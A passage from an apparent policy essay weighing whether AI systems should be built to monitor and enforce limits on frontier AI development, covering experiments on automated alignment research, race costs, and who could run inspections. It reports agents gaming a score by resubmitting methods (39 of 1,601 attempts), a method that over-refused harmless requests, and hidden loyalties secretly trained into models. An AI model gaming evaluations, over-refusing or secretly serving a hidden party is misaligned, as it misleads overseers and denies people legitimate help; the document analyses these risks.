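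For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's results on a test that the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety worked on ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. However, the agents could try about 150 methods and learn from the results, and the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' best score is also inflated because it was chosen from so many noisy scores.

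The fixes were useful but incomplete. In the main sycophancy run, the best method achieved only about 26% of the possible improvement. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods still passed the check for lost abilities because, with only 200 questions, it could not reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

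The experiment also showed how much depends on who chooses the tests. When a team of agents worked on a single test for prompt injection, its best method achieved 71% of the possible improvement, but it made the model worse on one related test and barely better on another. In a separate run on a larger model, the highest-scoring version scored 48, compared with 22 for the eventual winner, but it refused too many harmless requests. The researchers had expected this trick and set a rule against it. A further check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance.

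In a smaller trial, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. That version had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The trial measured only those ten faults, but it suggests that some alignment research on a new model doesn't require a researcher as capable as that model.

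AI did much worse without a score to aim at. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and access to the web and to chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

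They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including debugging machines and running hundreds of experiments, and each started with ideas similar to the authors'. But they gave up on good ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

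Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them, and the reviewers had their own answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Developers have released stronger models since, so these results can't establish what AI is unable to do now.

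OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's everyday use of AI agents. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its human researchers worked. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

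These are OpenAI's own measurements. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the company left out tasks with unclear outcomes. But the results fit the other two studies, in which AI was good at engineering and at improving a score that people had defined, but much weaker at deciding what was worth doing.

### How far the order holds

The argument that restraint support needs less capability is strongest for work that people have already reduced to a clear question. Comparing chip sales with customs records or looking for new construction near power lines takes a lot of labour but little originality. Current agents should also be good at improving the tools for this work if someone provides a way to measure improvement. For instance, a laboratory could give agents recordings of chips' power use, some made during hidden training runs, and ask them to improve the program that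 detects those runs.

Governments can also make up for some missing verification technology with physical access. Scher and Thiergart note that many of the ideal tools do not exist yet, but that inspecting data centres in person can often do the same job. Alignment researchers have no equivalent, because access to today's systems does not let them observe how a future superintelligence would behave.

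However, comparing the simplest monitoring with the whole of alignment research is misleading. AI already helps alignment researchers in modest ways, such as by flagging suspicious reasoning or interpreting parts of a model's internal workings. If that counts as useful, AI became capable enough to support alignment research some time ago. If AI must fully replace the best experts to count, then restraint support should face the same standard, and no existing system could run an inspectorate or negotiate a treaty without people.

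Hardware research may need more capability than alignment research. An engineer designing a chip that can prove what it has been running has to anticipate attacks by states that will own the chip and can take it apart. Manufacturing each prototype can take months, whereas Chen and colleagues' agents could test a training method in half an hour. The goals are also unsettled. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found that researchers had hardly examined many questions about how to put verification into practice. An agent that is good at improving a score would be little help until someone had decided what a secure device must do, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study made that kind of decision badly.

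Violators can also raise the capability required over time by inventing new tricks, so a model that detects every trick known in January may miss some by June. A fix for sycophancy does not face this problem, although it may stop working when the developer trains the model further. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would persist after further training.

Even where restraint support needs less capable AI, it may take longer to have any effect. A developer can put a better training method into its next model within weeks, but a better way to analyse satellite images doesn't help restrain development until governments have agreed on a limit and on what to do about violations. If people wait for the AI to be ready before working on those agreements, they could lose the advantage of needing only a weak model.

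### A test with weaker models

Researchers could test the empirical part of this disagreement by giving the same restraint and alignment tasks to successively weaker models and finding where each model fails. The 2026 studies do not do this. The trial in which Sonnet 5 worked on Opus 4.8 comes closest, but the two models scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. That gap is too small to show how weak a model could be and still do useful research.

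A fair test would include easy and hard tasks of both kinds:

- **Monitoring:** find undeclared data centres in images and diverted chips in trade records, with some planted by the organisers.
- **Inspection:** read a company's code and answer an agreed question, when an expert has tried to hide a violation.
- **Drafting:** write a rule that a team of lawyers then tries to evade.
- **Hardware:** find a security flaw in a prototype, and then propose a repair that survives a new attack.
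- **Alignment:** repeat Chen and colleagues' experiments, for which they have published the code, and attempt several open-ended questions of the kind that Kirgis and colleagues used.

The organisers should set the pass marks before the test and base them on how people would use the results. A model that sorts images for human analysts can be allowed many more mistakes than an inspector whose alarms lead to sanctions, as the false-alarm example showed. The organisers should also run the monitoring and inspection tasks twice, once with ordinary attempts at concealment and once with an opponent who uses the strongest available model. If a weak model passes only the easier version, the capability needed depends on the opponent and will rise as violators get better AI.

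Suppose models that score 135 on the index can sort satellite images, inspection and work on measured alignment faults both require a score of 150, and no model can do hardware repairs or open-ended alignment research. Carlsmith's suggestion would then be right for sorting images but unsupported for inspection, and the test could not rank the two hardest tasks. A single average for restraint support would hide these results.

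A weak model may fail because the organisers gave it poor instructions or unsuitable tools, so they should put similar effort into getting the best work from each model. Weaker models are usually cheaper, and ten attempts by a cheap model may be better than one by an expensive model, so the organisers should also compare them at equal cost. The open-ended questions must stay unpublished until every model has finished, or later models could look up the answers. Testing five models on two such questions, at $3,000 per model per question, would cost up to $30,000 in credits. The experts' time would be harder to get, since they need days to review a paper properly.

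If an existing model passes a test on a restraint support task, nobody needs to build a stronger one for that task under those conditions. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model might still succeed with better instructions, ordinary software or human help. A developer who wants to train a new model for restraint support should therefore be able to name a task that the best existing models failed after a serious attempt to help them succeed.

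## Existing, adapted or new: how each choice affects the race

When the best existing models fail a task, the sponsor (whoever pays for the work) can adapt one with better tools and specialised training before ordering a more capable model. For example, a customs service might ask a current model to compare shipping records. If the model made too many mistakes, the service could connect it to a database of chip serial numbers and train it on 10,000 invented smuggling cases. The service would have a reason to pay for a new frontier model only if that failed too.

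The choice between an existing, adapted or new AI system affects whether premises 2 and 3 of the bootstrapping objection hold. Premise 2 is that the project causes AI development that would not otherwise happen. Premise 3 is that the harm from this development outweighs the benefit of the restraint.

### How a project could speed up the race

Using an existing model adds the least to the race, because its capabilities are already available. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an existing Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

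Adapting a model can help other developers more than the sponsor expects. To teach a model to find hidden training runs in a company's code, a developer needs thousands of practice problems whose answers a program can check. AI companies use the same kind of practice to make their models better at programming, and *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) calls it a key driver of recent progress. If the sponsor published its problems, any company could train a coding model on them. The sponsor can limit the harm by keeping the problems private or by training the model only on narrow material, such as customs forms or power recordings, which would be much less useful to a company in the race. A developer that trains a new frontier model learns how to make general AI more capable, and employees who leave can take that knowledge with them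 even if the developer publishes nothing.

A new model also gives thieves something they cannot get elsewhere. The Institute for Progress, the think tank that published Fist and colleagues' report, warns that AI companies cannot currently stop well-resourced, state-backed hackers from stealing a model's weights. Rivals can also distil a model by training their own on its answers. An adapted open-weight model exposes much less, because a thief gains only the specialised skill. That skill might help a violator practise evading inspectors, but it would hardly help anyone build a better general model.

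Using a new frontier model for confidential inspections would also require the sponsor to give that model to the rival whose development it wants to limit, because both sides need to examine the inspector's weights. If the sponsor refused, the rival would probably refuse the inspection.

A sponsor that only buys access to a model adds little to the developer's revenue. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, so a sponsor that spent $50 million a year on Anthropic's models would add less than 0.1%. The sponsor might not need to pay a frontier developer at all, since Cloutier and colleagues think the best open-weight models can now do many of the same coding and agentic tasks. A new model would affect the race more, because the developer would want to sell it to other customers, and those sales would help pay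 for the next one.

Skilled people are scarcer than money. Even on an optimistic count, the Institute for Progress finds barely 50 people in the world working on technical verification. If a project to train a new model hired ten of them, it would take a fifth of the field away from building the taps and sensors that inspectors still lack. A project that hired engineers from frontier companies to build sensors would add people to the field, and might slow those companies slightly.

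Rival governments will also react to what they think a project is for. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that if American AI development looks threatening enough, it may raise the risk of extreme preventive action against the United States, even if AI could never shift the balance of power as far as rivals fear. They suggest that the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. A model that reads customs forms is unlikely to alarm rivals, but a secret programme to train a stronger model for disabling foreign data centres would undermine such an assurance, even if its sponsor meant to use the model only against violators.

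Any of the three choices can become an excuse for going faster. One of Carlsmith's worries about using AI for safety is that people may cite the idea as "cover" while they push ahead with dangerous development. OpenAI, for instance, gives alignment and defence as part of its reason for automating AI research, because a system that can do AI research can also do safety research. The company adds that this does not necessarily make rapid self-improvement a good outcome to pursue. But because the same system would serve both purposes, outsiders can learn little about a company's priorities from its building one. The excuse is most convincing when the sponsor wants a new model, because the safety project then does need the frontier to advance.

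### Counting the months

A simple account puts these effects together. It turns the earlier inequality, *p* × *G* > *C*, into a number of months:

net months gained = (rise in the chance of a working agreement × months the agreement would buy) − months by which the project advances the frontier.

The figures below are invented. They assume that a working agreement would slow AI development by 24 months.

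| Choice | Rise in the chance of agreement | Months gained | Months the frontier advances | Net months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 2 points | 0.48 | 0 | +0.48 |
| Adapted model | 5 points | 1.2 | 0.25 | +0.95 |
| New model | 10 points | 2.4 | 3 | −0.6 |

The new model raises the chance of agreement five times as much as the existing one, but it still loses time. To break even, it would have to raise that chance by 12.5 percentage points (3 ÷ 24 = 12.5%). Breaking even is too low a standard, because the sponsor could have adapted a model instead, and matching the adapted model would take an increase of about 16.5 points.

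All three inputs are guesses. No government has yet agreed to a binding limit on frontier AI, so there is no past case for estimating how much a better tool would help. The months gained from an agreement depend on how long the parties keep it and how well they enforce it. The advance of the frontier is a little easier to estimate, because a sponsor can ask other companies when they expect to finish comparable models. But CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release, which is patchy. The evidence also conflicts. According to the Institute for Progress, Anthropic's own tests suggest that its Mythos models began a faster trend, while independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

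A sponsor should therefore try a range of figures. If the new model adds 3 to 20 points and advances the frontier by half a month to six months, the result could range from a loss of 5.3 months to a gain of 4.3 months. If an existing model adds 0 to 4 points and does not advance the frontier, the result could range from no change to a gain of about one month. A cautious sponsor might choose the existing model even if it expected the new one to do slightly better on average.

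The calculation becomes misleading once the project is under way. After the developer has trained the new model, the three months are lost whatever the sponsor does next, so finishing the project looks worthwhile if it raises the chance of agreement at all. The sponsor has to do the calculation before training starts, and decide then what would make it stop the project.

### The reply that someone will build it anyway

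A defender of the new model can argue that the project did not cause the three months, because another company would have trained an equivalent model anyway. If so, premise 2 is false.

The reply holds even if it is not certain that another company would have trained such a model anyway. If there is a 90% chance that one would have, the expected advance falls from 3 months to 0.3, and the new model gains 2.1 months instead of losing 0.6. With the table's figures, it gains time whenever that chance is above 20%. The reply is even stronger for a sponsor that waits for companies to release their models and then buys access, because nobody trains a model because of that sponsor.

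But the forecast that companies will build the next model anyway could prove wrong, because the people who run them can change their minds. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* described Amodei as "saying flat out that others will go ahead regardless". Amodei has since called for a slower pace, and Anthropic has delayed a training run. A sponsor of restraint support is also trying to make the forecast false. If its project succeeds, companies will not build the next model on schedule, so its plan cannot also assume that they will.

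The reply fails when governments or companies treat the helper as a reason to continue development. Suppose governments have a 20% chance of agreeing on a slowdown with existing tools, but the promise of a helper that inspects better persuades some of them to wait. If waiting lowers that chance to 12%, the helper's net benefit shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2. Even if the helper has only a 10% chance of causing a three-month advance, the expected gain falls from 2.1 months to about 0.2. If a company also uses the helper to justify bringing its next model forward by a month, the result is an expected loss of about 0.8 months.

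A sponsor can test for this by asking whether the developer would keep the same training schedule if the restraint project ended. If it would, the reply holds. But if the developer has told regulators that it must keep training because inspectors need the next model, the project is contributing to the race.

### Racing to the brink

Some sponsors may prefer to let AI advance until it can help more, and only then press for a slowdown. In Carlsmith's rough outline of such strategies, developers reach the sweet spot, stay there as long as possible, learn to get useful work out of their models, do a lot of safety work, and hope that things are then much better. He warns that every step may be difficult and that staying in the sweet spot may take significant restraint.

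For restraint support, this makes the plan circular. Developers would race to build a tool that helps them stop, but they would have to stop before it had helped them, or they would overshoot the sweet spot. The plan makes sense only if some weaker arrangement, such as a domestic law, can already hold them at the sweet spot for a while. A sponsor who relies on the plan should be able to name that arrangement.

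Carlsmith's warning about promises to brake at the last moment applies here, because a company would be most tempted to carry on just after reaching the sweet spot. Its models would probably be able to speed up AI research a great deal, its investors would be waiting for the next product, and its rivals would be close behind.

The case for waiting is that a month of slowdown in the sweet spot may be worth more than a month lost today. If it is worth twice as much, the new model in the table gains 1.8 months instead of losing 0.6. But a sponsor can count this extra value only if it has good reason to think the companies will stop and use the time for safety.

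Carlsmith also worries that companies will give too little of their AI labour to safety. AI companies already employ many people who could work on alignment or verification, but they assign most of them to making models more capable. A company that says it must do this to stay competitive could say the same when its workers are AI systems. The danger may be more obvious by then, as the company might reply, but its promise to change priorities later is more credible if it has already begun to change them. If the new model did only half the promised restraint work and added 5 points instead of 10, the project would lose 1.8 months.

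A small share of a company's AI labour could be enough for some of the work. Sorting satellite images takes far less computing power than training frontier models, so 5% of that labour might do a lot for monitoring. Sponsors should therefore ask for a fixed amount of work on named tasks as well as a percentage.

### How soon a lead expires

A new model is most attractive if it would put inspectors well ahead of violators. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated how long such a lead lasts against open-weight models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months.

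That figure uses a generous standard. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, Epoch AI re-estimated them many times from random samples of the results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time. If the open model must have the higher estimated score, the lag is six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it came out in April 2026. That was above the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August, but below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached in November.

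Both estimates may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their best models. Other estimates are somewhat longer. The Institute for Progress puts the lag of Chinese and open-weight models at about eight months. For cyber capabilities, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute estimate of four to seven months, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October.

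A lead of four to eight months is short compared with the time it takes to put a new inspector into use. Suppose a sponsor has one ready in January and the governments spend a year negotiating. By the time inspections begin, anyone may be able to download a model that is about as capable. The sponsor could have waited and downloaded that model too, and both sides could have examined its weights. Waiting has a drawback if the tool would have helped during the negotiations. It also depends on someone else building a frontier model for others to follow, so it helps little if the sponsor's own project would be the leader.

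A short lead is a particular problem for cyber enforcement, because the tool can do harm if misused. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the lag before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare, and warns that publishing the weights of a dangerous model creates an irreversible risk. If a sponsor advances frontier cyber capabilities by three months, hospitals and power companies may have three months less to prepare for the open-weight models that follow.

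### Paying for verification instead

A sponsor can also improve the chance of an agreement without any new frontier training. Fist and colleagues' report, which the Institute for Progress published in August 2026, makes 23 recommendations for the US government and AI companies. They do not say that AI development should slow down now. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version, they say that they "aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides". They want preparations that would be worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be small, and they set five criteria for them:

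1. The measure targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
4. It does not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
5. It does not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

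Six of the recommendations concern verification. A consortium of government and industry would set goals, pay technical teams and give them chips to experiment on. Access to hardware is a major obstacle because a single rack of advanced AI servers can cost more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. The consortium would also coordinate construction of a pilot data centre that outsiders could fully verify. Two government science agencies would fund further research, and the intelligence agencies would improve their monitoring of foreign computing power.

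One proposal is a contest in which each team gets a small cluster of AI chips and signs mock agreements with the others, such as a promise to run finished models but not train new ones. The organisers would pay prizes to teams that broke an agreement without being caught, and to teams that proved someone else had broken one. The Institute for Progress accepts that no contest could match the efforts of a real intelligence service, but the results would at least replace some of the guesses in the monthly account. A network tap that withstood six months of attacks would be better evidence of whether an agreement would work than a developer's opinion.

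Simpler prizes could go to anyone who solves a well-defined problem, such as making cryptographic proofs about AI work efficient enough to use. The report's precedent is ZPrize, an industry-funded competition that paid out more than $4 million for speeding up similar cryptography. Average speeds rose by a factor of 2.3 to 11.3, depending on the category.

None of this requires a model beyond the frontier. The Institute for Progress includes AI inspectors among the technologies it wants to develop, but only in combination with other methods. The tools could also be useful without a treaty. Companies could use them, for instance, to prove to one another that they were not training models on dangerous virology data. This work advances the frontier by close to zero months, so any increase in the chance of agreement is a gain.

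The proposals could also become an excuse for delay, since a government can fund prizes for years without deciding on a limit. Seven of the other recommendations could affect the race directly, because they aim to extend the American lead over China through tighter chip controls, better security, more electricity and easier construction of data centres. The Institute for Progress estimates that in the best case the lead could grow from about eight months to more than two years, which would let American companies spend more of their computing power on safety. But companies might use the extra electricity to train larger models, and China might see a two-year American lead as the kind of threat that Patell and Guest describe. A sponsor can support the verification proposals without supporting these seven.

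### A checklist for sponsors

Before work starts, the sponsor should:

- name the task, and show that existing and adapted models failed it after a serious attempt;
- publish its estimates of the three inputs, as ranges, and let outside critics replace them with their own;
- compare the project with the best cheaper option, including waiting six months for an open-weight model;
- obtain a written commitment to a fixed amount of work on restraint, which outside auditors can check;
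- bar the developer from using a new model to speed up its other AI research for a set time (Lifland and colleagues suggest, as a general rule, that companies use only models that finished training about nine months earlier);
- agree with the developer that neither will cite the project as a reason to postpone a limit.

Auditors will be able to check the commitment on restraint work more easily if the developer publishes the code and results, because they will not have to judge which research is really about safety. Lifland and colleagues propose the same for safety work in general. Some inspection methods would have to stay secret, so the sponsor should list those exceptions in advance.

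During the work, these are signs that the project is drifting towards general capability:

- The team reports scores on general coding or reasoning tests, but not how many planted violations the model found.
- The developer adds training data that has nothing to do with the task.
- Product teams start using the model or its training methods.
- The team asks for more computing power before it has tried better tools or a second source of evidence.
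- Deadlines for the restraint tool slip while the general model stays on schedule.
- The developer tells legislators that a limit should wait for the tool.

The first of these can have an innocent explanation, since developers test for general skills to check whether a model has become dangerous. If two or three occur together, the sponsor should suspend payment until auditors have investigated.

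The sponsor should stop the training, and use a cheaper option where there is one, if:

- an existing or open-weight model passes the task;
- the estimated net gain falls below that of the best alternative (in the invented example, if the new model would add less than about 16.5 points);
- the governments that would have to accept the tool say that they will not;
- the developer misses its commitment on restraint work twice;
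- someone steals the weights, or the developer cannot show that they are secure;
- an agreement comes into force that forbids further training of this kind.

The contract should let the sponsor stop the project without the developer's consent, and should specify who keeps the model. If the developer is free to finish and sell the model after the sponsor withdraws, it can still advance the frontier by three months.

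## Who could be trusted to build and run the system

A sponsor could satisfy every item on that checklist and still end up with a system that nobody will allow into a data centre. Premise 4 of the bootstrapping objection is that the parties subject to the limits would not trust any available builder.

One organisation can build the system and another can run it. For example, a company might train the model while inspectors from two governments run it. The builder could give the model a hidden loyalty, which is a trained tendency to secretly serve some person or state while appearing neutral. The operator could misuse even a model with no hidden loyalty by choosing which sites it inspects, keeping data that should be deleted, or suppressing its findings.

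| Candidate | What it does best | Conflict of interest | What others would fear | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company | Already has the models, staff and chips | The limits would restrict its own products | Biased verdicts and stolen trade secrets | Outside evaluators with an employee's access and the right to publish |
| One government | Can compel access at home | Wants to stay ahead of its rivals | Espionage abroad, concentrated power at home | Divided control at home, equal inspection rights for rivals |
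| Two rivals, each with its own system | Neither has to trust the other's model | Each wants to excuse itself and accuse the other | Spying and false accusations | Limits on data, and joint visits to disputed sites |
| Jointly built system | Gives one verdict that both sides agreed to accept | Each wants a hidden advantage in the design | A backdoor, or a flaw that neither side noticed | Separate examination by each side with its own tools |
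| International body | Can apply the same rules to many states | Depends on powerful members for money and access | Spies on the staff, and leniency towards powerful states | Automatic inspections and published rules |

### Frontier companies and embedded evaluators

A frontier company could start soonest, especially if one of its existing models is good enough. But the system would judge the company's own training runs as well as its competitors'. The competitors would expect the system to be lenient toward the company that built it, and would worry that inspection data would reach that company's research teams.

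Embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan for pacing AI, could be part of the answer. They are outsiders with continuing, employee-like access to a company. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Access to training is especially useful for finding a hidden loyalty, because a model may behave perfectly in every test even when its training data or instructions contain evidence of tampering.

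Anthropic and OpenAI have both started programmes. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

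In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as its own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

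OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI then signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors investigate.

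In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme but notes that none of the assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of embedding evaluators. OpenAI replies that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

Evaluators also need AI company employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

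Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord on independent evaluation, along with OpenAI and Anthropic. Evaluators under the accord could get much less access than an employee has.

Good access may not be enough if there are too few evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He noted that large banks get teams of resident examiners. Evaluators would have less to check in a restraint project. If the builder adapted an open-weight model using 10,000 invented smuggling cases, six people could examine the added training data in a few weeks.

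American evaluators who work inside an American company with its permission could reassure American competitors, but probably not the Chinese government, whose officials have little reason to rely on them.

### A system under one government

A government can order companies to open their data centres, prosecute managers who lie, and protect what its inspectors learn. It could run a monitoring system at home without a treaty. But whoever controls the system could use it to watch political opponents or business rivals.

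*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, describes a more extreme version of this danger. A few executives and security staff consider secretly changing the document that defines an AI's goals so that the AI works for them while appearing to obey its company and government. In one version of the story, a committee of executives and officials must approve every change to the document, and each member can read the records of how the others use the AI. This makes it harder for one member to plot against the rest, but the committee's ten to twenty members still control the system.

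A restraint system could use the same two safeguards and add people from outside the government, such as judges and members of opposition parties. These outsiders would need the right to see what the system had inspected and why, since a biased operator can do a lot of harm just by choosing targets.

Amodei's September essay drew a different objection from China. The essay called for a slower pace but also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. It also called for action against smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). China's foreign ministry responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, The Korea Times reported in *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The state-run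 Global Times called the essay "packed with containment provisions".

The ministry also said that all parties should work together on AI, so Beijing was not rejecting every form of restraint. But a monitoring system designed in Washington would look to Beijing like part of the same effort to contain China, particularly if the officials who ran it also enforced the chip controls. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that China wants to build its own institutions for AI governance. The United States would have the same reasons to distrust a system designed in China.

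The two governments could prepare the checks together instead. The Institute for Progress recommends using the US–China dialogue for this. Each government might still supervise its own companies, but the other would need a way to check that supervision. *Local detours on a narrow path* argues that regulators in a one-party state come under pressure from central government, local officials and companies, and cannot enforce rules that these groups find inconvenient. American regulators have more legal protection, but they answer to a president who wants American companies to win.

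### Two rivals with their own systems

Most pairs of rivals have solved this problem by inspecting each other. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) used an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties relied on inspectors from the parties themselves 95% of the time and on inspectors from an international institution 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties relied on inspectors from an international institution 47.4% of the time.

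Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, so the two countries did not have to find a third party that both trusted.

The figures show which inspectors governments accepted, but are weaker evidence of which worked best. They also exclude agreements that failed because the parties could not agree on inspectors. Still, they suggest that a deal between the United States and China is more likely to include mutual inspection than a neutral inspectorate.

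Mutual inspection can work even if both systems are biased. Suppose each country's system catches 95% of the rival's violations but only 60% of its own country's, because its builder made it lenient. If inspectors visit every site that either system flags, and the two systems make independent mistakes, only 2% of violations escape (5% × 40%). False accusations are a bigger problem, because a government could flag a site just to see inside. A yearly quota of visits would help, since every false accusation would use up a chance to catch a real violation. The parties would then have to agree on the number of visits, which the United States and the Soviet Union failed to do in 1963.

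### Plan A and its critics

The AI Futures Project has since published the most detailed plan for mutual inspection, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026). Unlike *AI 2027*, it is a recommendation, though it also takes the form of a story. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, explains the main steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
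2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres. The plan estimates that they could find 98.5% of them.
3. They move these chips to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors check the monitoring devices that reveal what the other's chips are doing.
4. Companies continue to develop AI below a ceiling on capability, which both governments raise at the same time.

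Alexander says the monitoring devices would take a year or two to prepare. He has recommended grants to organisations developing them, so he is not a neutral judge of their prospects. The plan also estimates that a covert project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

If the agreement collapses, each country can destroy much of the other's computing power, but would lose its own too. This threat is meant to deter cheating. Neither side has to trust a builder very much, because its own inspectors can examine the devices and its own analysts can read the results.

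The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In the plan's own example, a Chinese company in 2031 finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while it works. Chinese regulators think the method is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

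According to the critique, an international agreement is supposed to replace this kind of confrontation with rules. Governments would hesitate to give a rival power over their economies without knowing what steps would come between a disagreement and the destruction of their data centres. Danger from AI might also be harder to confirm than a nuclear attack, because radar can detect incoming missiles, while the warning about AI might come from a panel of experts who disagree.

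One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He argued that even having governments handle each case as it arises would be better than the present situation. That may be true, but it does not answer the objection that governments might refuse to sign. It is also unclear who could break a tie, since neither country is likely to let the other, or a group of smaller states, overrule it.

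A default rule could avoid the need for a tiebreaker. For example, a disputed training method might stay forbidden until both governments approve it. This would favour caution, though either government could abuse its veto to hold back a rival's best technology.

The monitoring devices also leave the hardest judgements to people. If a device shows that 3,000 chips are using more power than their declared work requires, officials have to decide whether the cause is a covert project or a faulty meter, and they may prefer the explanation that avoids a crisis. A regulator can also approve a company's weak safety case because the company is important to the economy, and more monitoring equipment would not correct either mistake.

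Mutual inspection also wouldn't protect citizens from both governments at once. Inspectors would need access to most of the world's AI use, and the critique points out that the plan guarantees privacy for consumer use only up to the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. The two governments could keep the inspections and drop the privacy rules. The author replied that the plan could work with much more private use, and that it would make power less concentrated by putting frontier AI in more companies and countries. But rivals check each other only where their interests conflict, and both governments might want to read their citizens' conversations with AI. The privacy rules therefore need defenders outside the two governments, such as courts and a public that can see how the system works.

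### One system built together

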